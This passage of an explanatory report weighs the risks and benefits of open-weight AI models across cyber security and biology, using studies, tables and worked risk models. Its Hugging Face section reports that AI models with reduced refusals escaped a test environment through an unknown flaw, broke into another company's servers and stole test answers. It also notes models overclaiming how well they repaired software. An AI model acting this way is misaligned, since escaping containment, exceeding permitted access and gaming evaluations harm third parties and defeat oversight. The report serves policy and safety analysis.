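The letter's signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which runs much of the internet. Anyone can read the code of Linux, an open-source operating system, so many people can look for flaws and fix them. Masnick likewise argues that openness has historically led to faster repairs than secrecy. By analogy, researchers who have a model's weights should be able to find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

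Open weights let researchers do some work that a closed model doesn't permit. They can record the model's internal activity, change that activity to see how the output differs, retrain the model, or repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*).

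But nobody can read and repair trillions of weights the way a programmer can find a faulty line of code, change it and check that the rest still works. Researchers mostly discover a model's faults by testing its behaviour, and they try to correct them with more training, which may leave the faults in place under conditions they didn't test.

People keep using outdated software, but its security flaws endanger them, so they have a reason to install the update. If a model can write attacks, however, the people who most want to keep the old version are attackers, and a corrected release doesn't change their copies. A closer software comparison for a dangerous model would be Metasploit, a free collection of tools for breaking into computers that both security professionals and criminals use. Whether publishing such a tool is a good idea depends on which group benefits more.

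Anthropic disputes that open weights *necessarily* make safeguards easier to develop, but Amodei does not reject openness altogether. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as one promising way to make open-weight models safer. The committees estimate that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Outside researchers may therefore learn a great deal about building better safeguards without being able to make anyone use them.

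### Defenders and single points of failure

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July supports the signatories' argument that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment during an internal hacking evaluation and broken into Hugging Face's servers. When investigators tried to analyse the attack, closed American tools refused to work on the attacker's code. The investigators instead used the open-weight GLM-5.2, which reviewed more than 17,000 actions, according to The Next Web.

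A closed developer could solve this problem by giving vetted defenders a version that refuses less, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But someone has to decide who qualifies, and a small hospital's IT department may not be on the list when it needs help. Defenders and attackers can both use an open-weight model without anyone's approval, so the argument that open weights help defenders depends on which side gains more. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more, and gives biology as his example.

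The Hugging Face breach also supports the signatories' claim that closed models aren't inherently safe. The signatories warn that if a few companies supply all advanced AI, a break-in, a hidden fault or a government order at one of them could affect a huge number of customers at once. Open weights greatly reduce the danger of losing service, because independent copies keep running even if the developer's computers stop.

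Open weights do less to prevent shared faults. Every copy of a model starts with the same weights, so an attacker who learns to manipulate Qwen may be able to manipulate thousands of products derived from it. Ten different models from ten developers would therefore protect society better than ten thousand copies of one. Open weights add this kind of diversity only if they lead to more independent developers.

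### The marginal-risk test

Both sides can describe alarming things that people might do with an open-weight model. The marginal-risk test narrows the dispute to the harm that the model would add:

marginal risk = expected harm with the new model − expected harm without it

An assessor first picks a threat, such as an amateur trying to break into a company's network, and estimates how often attempts would succeed with existing tools. These tools include search engines, textbooks, older open-weight models, and closed models whose safeguards some people can bypass. The assessor then makes the same estimate with the new model also available and subtracts the first estimate from the second.

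Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of 100 attempts, attackers would succeed in 2 with the internet alone, in 5 if they could also use existing AI models, and in 6 if they had the new open-weight model as well. Compared with the internet alone, the new model accounts for up to 4 successes, but its marginal risk is only 1. A model can also attract more attackers, perhaps because it is cheap and nobody monitors its use. If attempts doubled to 200, the same success rate would produce 12 successes instead of 5, for a marginal risk of 7. An experiment that measures only how much a model helps one person would miss most of that increase.

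In July 2026 the marginal risk from open weights looked fairly small, at least for hacking, because K3 was much worse at it than the best closed models. Ball thought that models like K3 made the world a bit more dangerous, though not enough for most people to notice, and that he might accept open release at this level of marginal risk. Lambert guessed that even an open release of Claude Mythos would do relatively minor damage, but he acknowledged that public evidence was limited and that stronger models would eventually pose a more serious risk.

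The marginal risk became harder to dismiss in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits, as Mythos Preview can. How much risk it added depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 added little compared with all existing models, because Mythos Preview already had the ability. It added much more compared with the models criminals could use, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The second baseline makes more sense for misuse, since an ability that criminals can't reach doesn't help them. For the same reason, the baseline should include closed public models with their refusals and monitoring, while accounting for criminals who get past both.

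The baseline also moves with every release. Let H₀ be the expected yearly harm before any of a series of n models comes out, and Hₙ the harm after all of them. The marginal risks of the individual releases add up to

(H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁) + … + (Hₙ − Hₙ₋₁) = Hₙ − H₀

Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 2 units of harm. Ten models that each add 1 unit would all pass, though together they add 10. A developer deciding whether to release one model can reasonably take earlier releases as given, but a government choosing a rule for all future models can't, because its rule determines which of them are released.

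Timing also makes the baseline harder to agree on. If a competitor is certain to publish an equivalent model in three months, publishing now adds only three months of harm. But the competitor can make the same argument about the first developer, and if each uses the other to justify publishing, both publish immediately. The test also measures only harm, and a model with some marginal risk may still be worth publishing if defenders and ordinary users gain enough from it.

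### Whether testing would become a ban

Amodei wants the risks of open-weight models, and possible ways to reduce them, to "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from testing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes something similar, in which models would have to pass tests to gain access to the American market.

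Masnick thinks this amounts to an indirect ban. In his paraphrase, Anthropic opposes banning open weights but would ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". He objects particularly to the crackdown on distillation. He argues that if tests can catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, stopping distillation adds nothing to safety and only removes cheap competitors. He also expects mandatory testing to turn into costly paperwork that only the largest companies can manage.

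Masnick's point about distillation is sound when it comes to misuse. But Amodei supports the crackdown mainly to keep China from catching up at the frontier, and a safety test wouldn't prevent that. Masnick's own doubts about the accusation against Moonshot also weaken his claim that a crackdown would be a ban in effect. If K3 relied little on distillation, developers can make good open-weight models without it.

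Testing could amount to a ban on the most capable open-weight models, though not on all of them. Assessors have to allow for people retraining an open-weight model, so it could fail a test that an equally capable closed model passes. Above some level of ability, every open-weight model might fail until developers find safeguards that survive retraining. Whether such a ban is justified depends on where the government sets the threshold. Anthropic would benefit from a low threshold, which is a good reason to have someone independent of the AI companies set it.

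### Open weights and investment in the frontier

Ball's main objection is economic. He calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage companies from spending on AI infrastructure. Lambert agrees on this point and explains that when a cheap open-weight model can do much of the same work, closed developers have to accept lower profit margins. They then have less to reinvest, and investors expect them to be worth less in the long run, so raising money gets harder.

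Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month until an open-weight model matches it, and nothing after that. The model is worth building if the match comes after eight months, when it has earned $4 billion, but not if it comes after four months, when it has earned only $2 billion.

Ball thinks a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure because no company can profit from it. He says that when he worked in government, supporters of open models lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

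Stout answers that private companies often supply things that are free to everyone. Linux reproduces many functions of Windows, yet it became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made money from the products around it. Nvidia's $26 billion plan fits this pattern, since free models increase demand for its chips. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's position. Customers who value frontier models highly will keep paying for them, so if customers switch to free ones, the extra ability wasn't worth the price to them.

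The example with the four-month lag shows a gap in this reply, since customers may value a model highly and still not pay for it long enough to cover its cost. Linux is also an imperfect precedent, because its contributors improved it piece by piece, while a frontier model needs a huge investment before it earns anything. But customers don't all leave on the day an open-weight model catches up, and by then a closed developer usually has a better model on sale. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that K3's debut rattled investors, but OpenAI and Anthropic went on preparing their share sales. Ball may well be right that open weights reduce investment, but nobody has measured by how much.

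Lambert welcomes the slowdown he expects. He thinks it would give society more time to deal with new capabilities and concentrate less power in a few companies, while cheaper models spread the benefits of existing AI. People who think frontier AI is advancing too fast could therefore accept Ball's prediction and count it in favour of open weights. Lambert still wants the best closed models to stay several months ahead, so that developers can initially control access to the most dangerous capabilities.

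## Cyber security: whether wide access favours attackers or defenders

Hacking is the best place to look for evidence on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capable model, because both sides already use AI and researchers can count some of the results.

### How the balance changes with scale

Whether a technology favours attack or defence can depend on how much both sides invest. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conclude that when both sides invest more, the extra investment often helps attackers at first and defenders later. A wall along half a border does little good, because an army can go round it, but spending twice as much closes the gap. France never extended the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany's invasion plan in the Second World War took advantage of that.

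In software, the gaps are zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix them don't. Suppose a program has N flaws, and that the attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's enough to find D. Each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (N − D)/N of having escaped the defender, so

expected zero-days = A × (N − D)/N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 zero-days. If each finds 50, the number rises to 25. If each finds 90, it falls to 9, and if both find all 100, it is zero.

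For simplicity, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none are left. The pattern still holds if the two sides' discoveries overlap somewhat, and overlap helps the defender. If both sides use the same AI model and find the same 50 flaws, the attacker has no zero-days, rather than the 25 expected from independent searches. This is a reason to give defenders the same tools as attackers, though in 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe had no data on how much automated discoveries overlap.

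The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice somebody has to write a fix and every user has to install it. If that happens in time for only a share f of the flaws the defender finds, the attacker can use

A × (1 − f × D/N)

of them. The table assumes 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if all are fixed | If 80% are fixed | If 26% are fixed |
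|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 44 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 69 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 74 |

The attacker's position is best when each side finds N/(2f) flaws. If f is below one half, that is more flaws than exist, so the attacker gains whenever both sides increase their effort. The 26 percent figure measures something slightly different. Hive Security (2026) takes it from Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, in which organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of those under active attack, down from 38 percent the year before.

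### The precedent of automated tools

Automated tools have sharply improved flaw-finding in software before. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and record which ones make it crash. Symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would send a program down each possible path. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that these tools have long been far better than people at finding flaws on a large scale. Anyone could download them, and they came to be used mainly for defence. Defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing, and the cyber-defence industry paid for much of the work.

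This is good evidence that wide access can favour defenders, but a fuzzer mostly only finds crashes. Turning a crash into a working attack usually took a specialist, who was hard to find. A model such as GLM-5.3 can do that too, so it can give unskilled attackers the working attacks that fuzzers never did. The earlier transition was also rough. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that when internet attacks were new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

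### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Once someone has found a flaw, an attacker only needs to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. A defender has to write a patch, test that it stops the attack without breaking anything else, and install it on every affected machine. AI is most useful for finding flaws and writing exploits and patches, because that work is mostly reading and writing code. It can help with testing if the tests are automated. It can do much less to help a hospital that must check that its patient monitors still work after an update but can't switch them off on a weekday.

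Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, measures the danger from a flaw by its exposure window, the time between the first reliable exploit and the completed repair:

exposure = repair time − exploit time (or zero, if the repair comes first)

The next table applies this to a flaw in software that a technology company and a hospital both use. All the numbers are invented and are in days from the flaw's discovery.

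| | Company before AI | Company with AI | Hospital before AI | Hospital with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier writes the patch | 14 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| Customer tests it | 3 | 1 | 30 | 25 |
| Customer installs it | 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Total repair time | 18 | 4 | 104 | 87 |
| Attacker writes an exploit | 30 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Days exposed | 0 | 1 | 74 | 84 |

The hospital gets its repair 17 days sooner but is still worse off, because the exploit arrives 27 days sooner. The company is exposed for a day, but its software ends up with fewer flaws left to find. It may be able to protect itself during that day by switching off the affected feature.

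A patch protects customers who install it quickly but can put slower ones at risk, because attackers can study it to learn what flaw it fixes. GLM-5.3 similarly identified flaws in Firefox from their fixes.

The number of flaws found also matters. Suppose a team can fix 20 flaws a month and its tools used to find 10. AI can double the rate of discovery without causing trouble, but if it triples the rate, the backlog grows by 10 flaws every month. Faghani adds that an overloaded team gets worse at sorting, so serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. But AI eventually uses up the stock of old flaws, and after that people can find new ones only as fast as programmers introduce them. A team that can fix flaws faster than that will eventually clear its backlog.

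Faghani also simulated a network of 260 connected systems in which AI had made discovery eight times as fast. Doubling repair capacity left less damage (0.66 on the paper's risk scale) than weakening the links between systems by 60 percent (0.83), and doing both left slightly less again (0.62). This seems inconsistent with Faghani's abstract, which claims that separating systems can reduce damage more than faster repair in networks built around a few hubs, as the simulated one was. The inputs are assumptions, so the order of the results matters more than their size.

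Faster patching isn't always enough either. In one example from *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), another mathematical model, AI speeds up both attack and defence. Defenders patch flaws quickly enough but find them too slowly, so the number of exploits grows without limit.

### What defenders found and fixed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview. By May 22 they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

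Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Security firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. By then, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14 percent).

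The security expert Bruce Schneier found this suspicious, complaining in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing was patched, that Anthropic won't release the details, and that other models find flaws just as well. Anthropic has some reasonable explanations for the low number of patches. Maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, most of that time had not run out, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic also says that maintainers were overloaded and that some asked it to slow down. It says serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes flaws not yet patched.

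Companies patched far more flaws in their own code, using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 in three weeks. Not all of these were serious, so the comparison with the 75 is loose, but it suggests that the share of flaws that get fixed depends more on whether someone has the staff and authority to fix them than on which model found them.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes the same bottleneck. AI makes reports of flaws easy to produce, including bad ones, but it doesn't give an open-source project more maintainers or money. Some projects have stopped inviting reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* lists the reporting programme for cURL, a data transfer tool built into a vast range of software, among those that closed because of the backlog.

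Organisations were already taking longer to fix software flaws before Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's latest study covers November 2024 to October 2025. The median time to fix a flaw that attackers were known to be exploiting rose from 32 to 43 days, and the typical organisation had about 50 percent more critical flaws to deal with. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31 percent of breaches, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, making this a more common way in than stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame this more on organisations falling behind with patches than on attackers' use of AI. The change is therefore better evidence of how unprepared many defenders were than of what AI has done for attackers.

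### The cost of patching in a hurry

Installing patches faster is the obvious remedy, but untested patches can break things. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), found no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by hackers.

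The NSA's outage has the clearest link to AI. In October, AI helped to uncover sweeping flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and organisations rushed to patch them. On November 17 an internal NSA network for classified information went down. The NSA attributed this to scheduled maintenance, but the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said systems had failed to come back up after the PHP patching. The same day, US authorities urged organisations to install another patch, for a flaw in the Java language that a start-up had found with AI.

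Microsoft's outage is a weaker example. It came partly from a hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing in the summer. The outage has a reported link to AI, but Microsoft denies that AI was involved and hasn't said what the fix was for. One outage isn't enough to show a trend, but it does show why a hospital can't simply skip the 25 days of testing in the table, since a bad patch could shut down its systems as thoroughly as an attacker would.

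### AI at attack and repair

Justin Cappos, a professor of cyber security at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* by giving three AI systems the same 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory, once to exploit and once to repair.

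| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex seems to favour defenders, but the difference is small enough to be chance, and it comes from the model's weakness at attack. The newer GPT-5.5 managed 40 more attacks but only three more repairs. If later models follow the same pattern, each release will help attackers more than defenders, but two models are too few to establish that.

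These figures overstate how well the repairs worked, because a patch only had to stop the original exploit. In a separate experiment, Heldt and colleagues tried other exploits once the original had stopped working, and at least one succeeded in 92 of 524 tests. They also let an attacking model read the defender's changes and try again. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, although it won by default whenever the repair broke the program, and the rounds were not independent. The models also overrated their own work. In the tests on software whose flaws had no public solution, models claimed a complete repair in 12 cases that had a known score, and nine of those repairs fell short. People therefore still have to check the patches, which is already the slow part of the process.

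The results were more mixed for the software without public solutions, where the models did better at repair in two of the five environments and better at attack in three. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.59 at attack, almost the same as Claude Opus 5 at 0.60, and its 0.32 at repair was the highest of the seven systems. The sample is small and the two scales aren't strictly comparable. On this evidence, though, Z.ai gave both defenders and attackers one of the best tools available when it published the model's weights.

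### Attacks outside the laboratory

Nobody has a reliable count of attacks that succeeded because of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists documented uses in stealing credentials, scanning for weak systems and tampering with software that other companies rely on. In most of these cases, AI sped up or enlarged a familiar kind of attack. Recorded attacks have increased, but better detection could explain part of the rise. Attackers can adopt a new tool more easily than defenders, because a power company needs to know the tool is reliable before using it, while a criminal can tolerate failures.

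More recent evidence is more worrying. In November Google reported that criminals were using AI agents to work backwards from patches to the flaws they repair, as Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe, which endangers anyone slow to install patches. Models' hacking skills are also growing quickly. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. But AISI doesn't know how far these skills carry over to attacks on a well-guarded company.

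### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved capable AI in both the attack and the defence. When the company announced it on July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not yet know whose models were responsible. The intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered any public models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) points out that earlier attackers had used AI for separate tasks such as writing phishing emails, whereas here AI ran the whole operation.

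OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role five days later. It had reduced the refusals of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model to test what they could do. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the test.

AI helped the defenders too. Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alarms, flagged the break-in. When its staff tried to reconstruct the attack with closed models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reports that the unusable model came from a leading American company, which it doesn't name. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

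Each company drew a lesson that suits its business. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for every defender to have broad access to AI. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models, and encouraged others to apply.

Verified access would have solved the problem of refusals if Hugging Face had enrolled before the attack, but it would not have kept the evidence in-house. The log referred to credentials that the intruder had taken, and Hugging Face counts keeping this data on its own systems as a second benefit of GLM-5.2. With a hosted model, it might have sent the log to OpenAI before anyone knew whose models had broken in. Open weights therefore give a defender able to run its own model an advantage that an approval programme doesn't replace.

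But the incident is weak evidence for publishing the most dangerous models. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it was good enough because Hugging Face needed a model to read malicious code, not to build new exploits. A developer could weaken a model's offensive skills before publishing it, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, and still meet that need as long as the model could analyse attacks. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

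The incident also doesn't support a ban on open weights, since the intruding models were closed. Open weights helped Hugging Face partly because it had engineers and powerful servers. A hospital under the same attack would probably have had to call in a security firm, which could have used either an open-weight model or a closed one through verified access.

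## Biology: whether defence can keep up with attack

A software company can send one patch to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to pass through trials, factories and clinics, and then each person has to agree to take it. Meanwhile, a contagious pathogen spreads without further help from whoever released it. Computer worms also spread by themselves, but their victims can switch off a machine, wipe it and restore a backup. The theory that heavy investment eventually favours defenders depends on their being able to find and fix vulnerabilities, which is much harder in the human immune system than in software.

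Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. American regulators authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. Most of the eleven months in between went on trials and manufacturing, so an AI model that designed vaccines instantly would have saved very little time.

Attackers face slow steps too. Someone who knows in principle how to make a pathogen still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to get from written instructions. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, nobody fell seriously ill. AI helps attackers to the extent that it lowers these barriers.

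### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI help in a real laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off.

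Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

In Hong and colleagues' study, four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. Sixty-nine percent of AI users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the control group, though chance could explain the difference. AI users also got further through the procedures, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis pooling the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

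So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The low completion rate was a surprise. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 forecasters and experts before the results came out. They forecast that 12 percent would finish without AI and 27 percent with it.

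AI users also came to trust the models less over the weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and novices would have difficulty noticing these errors.

AI helped novices far more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult questions and programming problems from eight biology tests, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Of the novices, 47 had scientific training and could program, and each worked either with AI or with only the internet. The other ten had no scientific background and alternated between the two. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, and those with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

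The comparison with experts is a little unfair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The participants also knew whether they were using AI, and a few found questions from two public tests online. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice using AI might have gained more. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

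The two studies are compatible if knowledge was never the main obstacle. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that this is not reassuring, because they think safety assessments exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people struggle to put into words. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The laboratory trial partly supports them, since more than half of the control group learned to grow human cells, which biologists usually learn from a mentor, but almost all participants failed the later tasks.

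Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into a whole project. Neither study covers the most worrying users. People with some training might gain more from AI than novices, because they can spot its mistakes. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for studies of experts and for new trials about every six months. Both studies used models from mid-2025, which open-weight models have since overtaken in general ability. If open-weight models have improved as much in biology, the trials show roughly the minimum help anyone can now get from a model without safeguards.

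### How developers rate their models

Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the "high" level of biological risk on the company's own scale.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon of either kind, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 met CB-1 but not CB-2. It had found the same judgement difficult for Mythos 5, which it thought could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced attackers.

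Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November, by asking participants to use it on research projects about viruses that infect bacteria or about rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results, in which graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no project has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed poor judgement about which ideas were new and which details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would meet it. MCNAIR, which reviewed the rating of Mythos 5.1 from outside, wants third parties to assess such models.

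A developer that keeps its model closed can act on its ratings. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, even though this hindered ordinary researchers, because dangerous work can look like legitimate research. In September 2026 it also blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This doesn't prove that any of them meant to build a weapon, but it does show that developers have to watch trained people as well as novices. They can't do that once people have downloaded a model.

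There is less public evidence on open-weight models. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained them to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. It concluded that they posed no substantially greater danger than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Beam is an open-weight model announced in October. After it was tested alongside 12 other open models, its developer rated its effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited" in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That rating is not independent, and Beam is weaker than Kimi K3 on most of the general tests given to both. The joint assessment of K3 by UK AISI and CAISI concentrated on hacking, so it can't supply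 the missing evidence on biological risk.

### Defences and how long they take

Some biological defences make an attack harder to prepare, and others limit the harm once a pathogen is spreading. The table gives approximate times, which would vary with the pathogen and the country.

| Defence | Time needed | Effect on unknown agents | Does every supplier have to take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Quick for each order, but months or years to make universal | Weak, since it mostly looks for known hazards | Yes |
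| Early detection | Years to build a network, then days or weeks to spot an outbreak | Good if laboratories sequence everything in a sample | No, but regions without monitoring cause delays |
| Protective equipment | Days from a stockpile, months if factories have to expand | Good against most airborne agents | No |
| Cleaner indoor air | Years to install, then immediate | Good against most airborne agents | No |
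| Broad antivirals | Years to develop, then days or weeks from a stockpile | Only if the drug works on that family of viruses | No |
| Rapid vaccines | Eleven months for Covid-19, with an international target of 100 days | Possible, but only after scientists have identified the agent | No |

Many companies that make DNA to order voluntarily compare each request with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. But a customer whom one company refuses can try another, so screening by 95 percent of suppliers gives much less than 95 percent of the protection. Makers of machines that let laboratories produce their own DNA would have to build in the same checks. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, finds gaps in the American rules on DNA screening. Screening that relies on resemblance to known threats may also miss dangerous sequences designed with new AI tools.

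Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially at first. If cases double every five days, spotting an outbreak 30 days sooner means responding to one sixty-fourth as many cases. Sequencing all the genetic material in waste water or patients' samples can reveal a new virus that tests for particular viruses would miss. But governments still have to be willing to act on an early, uncertain warning.

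Masks and clean air work without anyone knowing what the pathogen is. They can also stop an outbreak without being perfect. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If masks halve transmission and better ventilation, filters or germ-killing ultraviolet light cut the rest by 40 percent, each person infects

3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

others, and the outbreak shrinks. In practice people take their masks off at home, where few have good filters. Factories also can't supply everyone at short notice, as hospitals discovered in 2020, so governments have to buy the equipment before they need it.

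Drugs and vaccines take the longest to develop. Pfizer's Covid-19 antiviral, Paxlovid, reached American patients about two years after scientists identified the virus, even though the company built on a compound from its earlier work on SARS. Stockpiling drugs that work against whole families of viruses would remove most of that delay, but only for families that researchers had chosen in advance. The 100-day target for vaccines also depends on earlier research, on factories standing ready and on the virus being suitable for a vaccine. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine after four decades of work.

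### Amodei against Kapoor and Narayanan

In the statement Anthropic published in July, Amodei worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. He contrasts this with defence, which he calls a "multi-year operational task in the best case", citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. The first vaccine took less than a year to develop, but about half of the world's people were still not fully vaccinated at the end of 2021, so his description fits the whole task of developing and distributing vaccines better than it fits development alone.

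In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI may make some information easier to get. But they argue that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical know-how, and that governments can intervene at each of these points. Besides better screening of DNA orders, they suggest tracking access to dangerous materials, using AI to assess new compounds and paying trusted experts to look for weaknesses in these controls. These measures would also work against an attacker who never used AI.

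The two sides are partly talking about different moments. Amodei compares an attack with a defence that starts after it, while Kapoor and Narayanan want to stop the attack during preparation. A simple model shows what they would have to agree on. Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of acquiring the knowledge, a 10 percent chance of getting the materials and a 10 percent chance of doing the practical work. The chance of succeeding at all three is

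0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002

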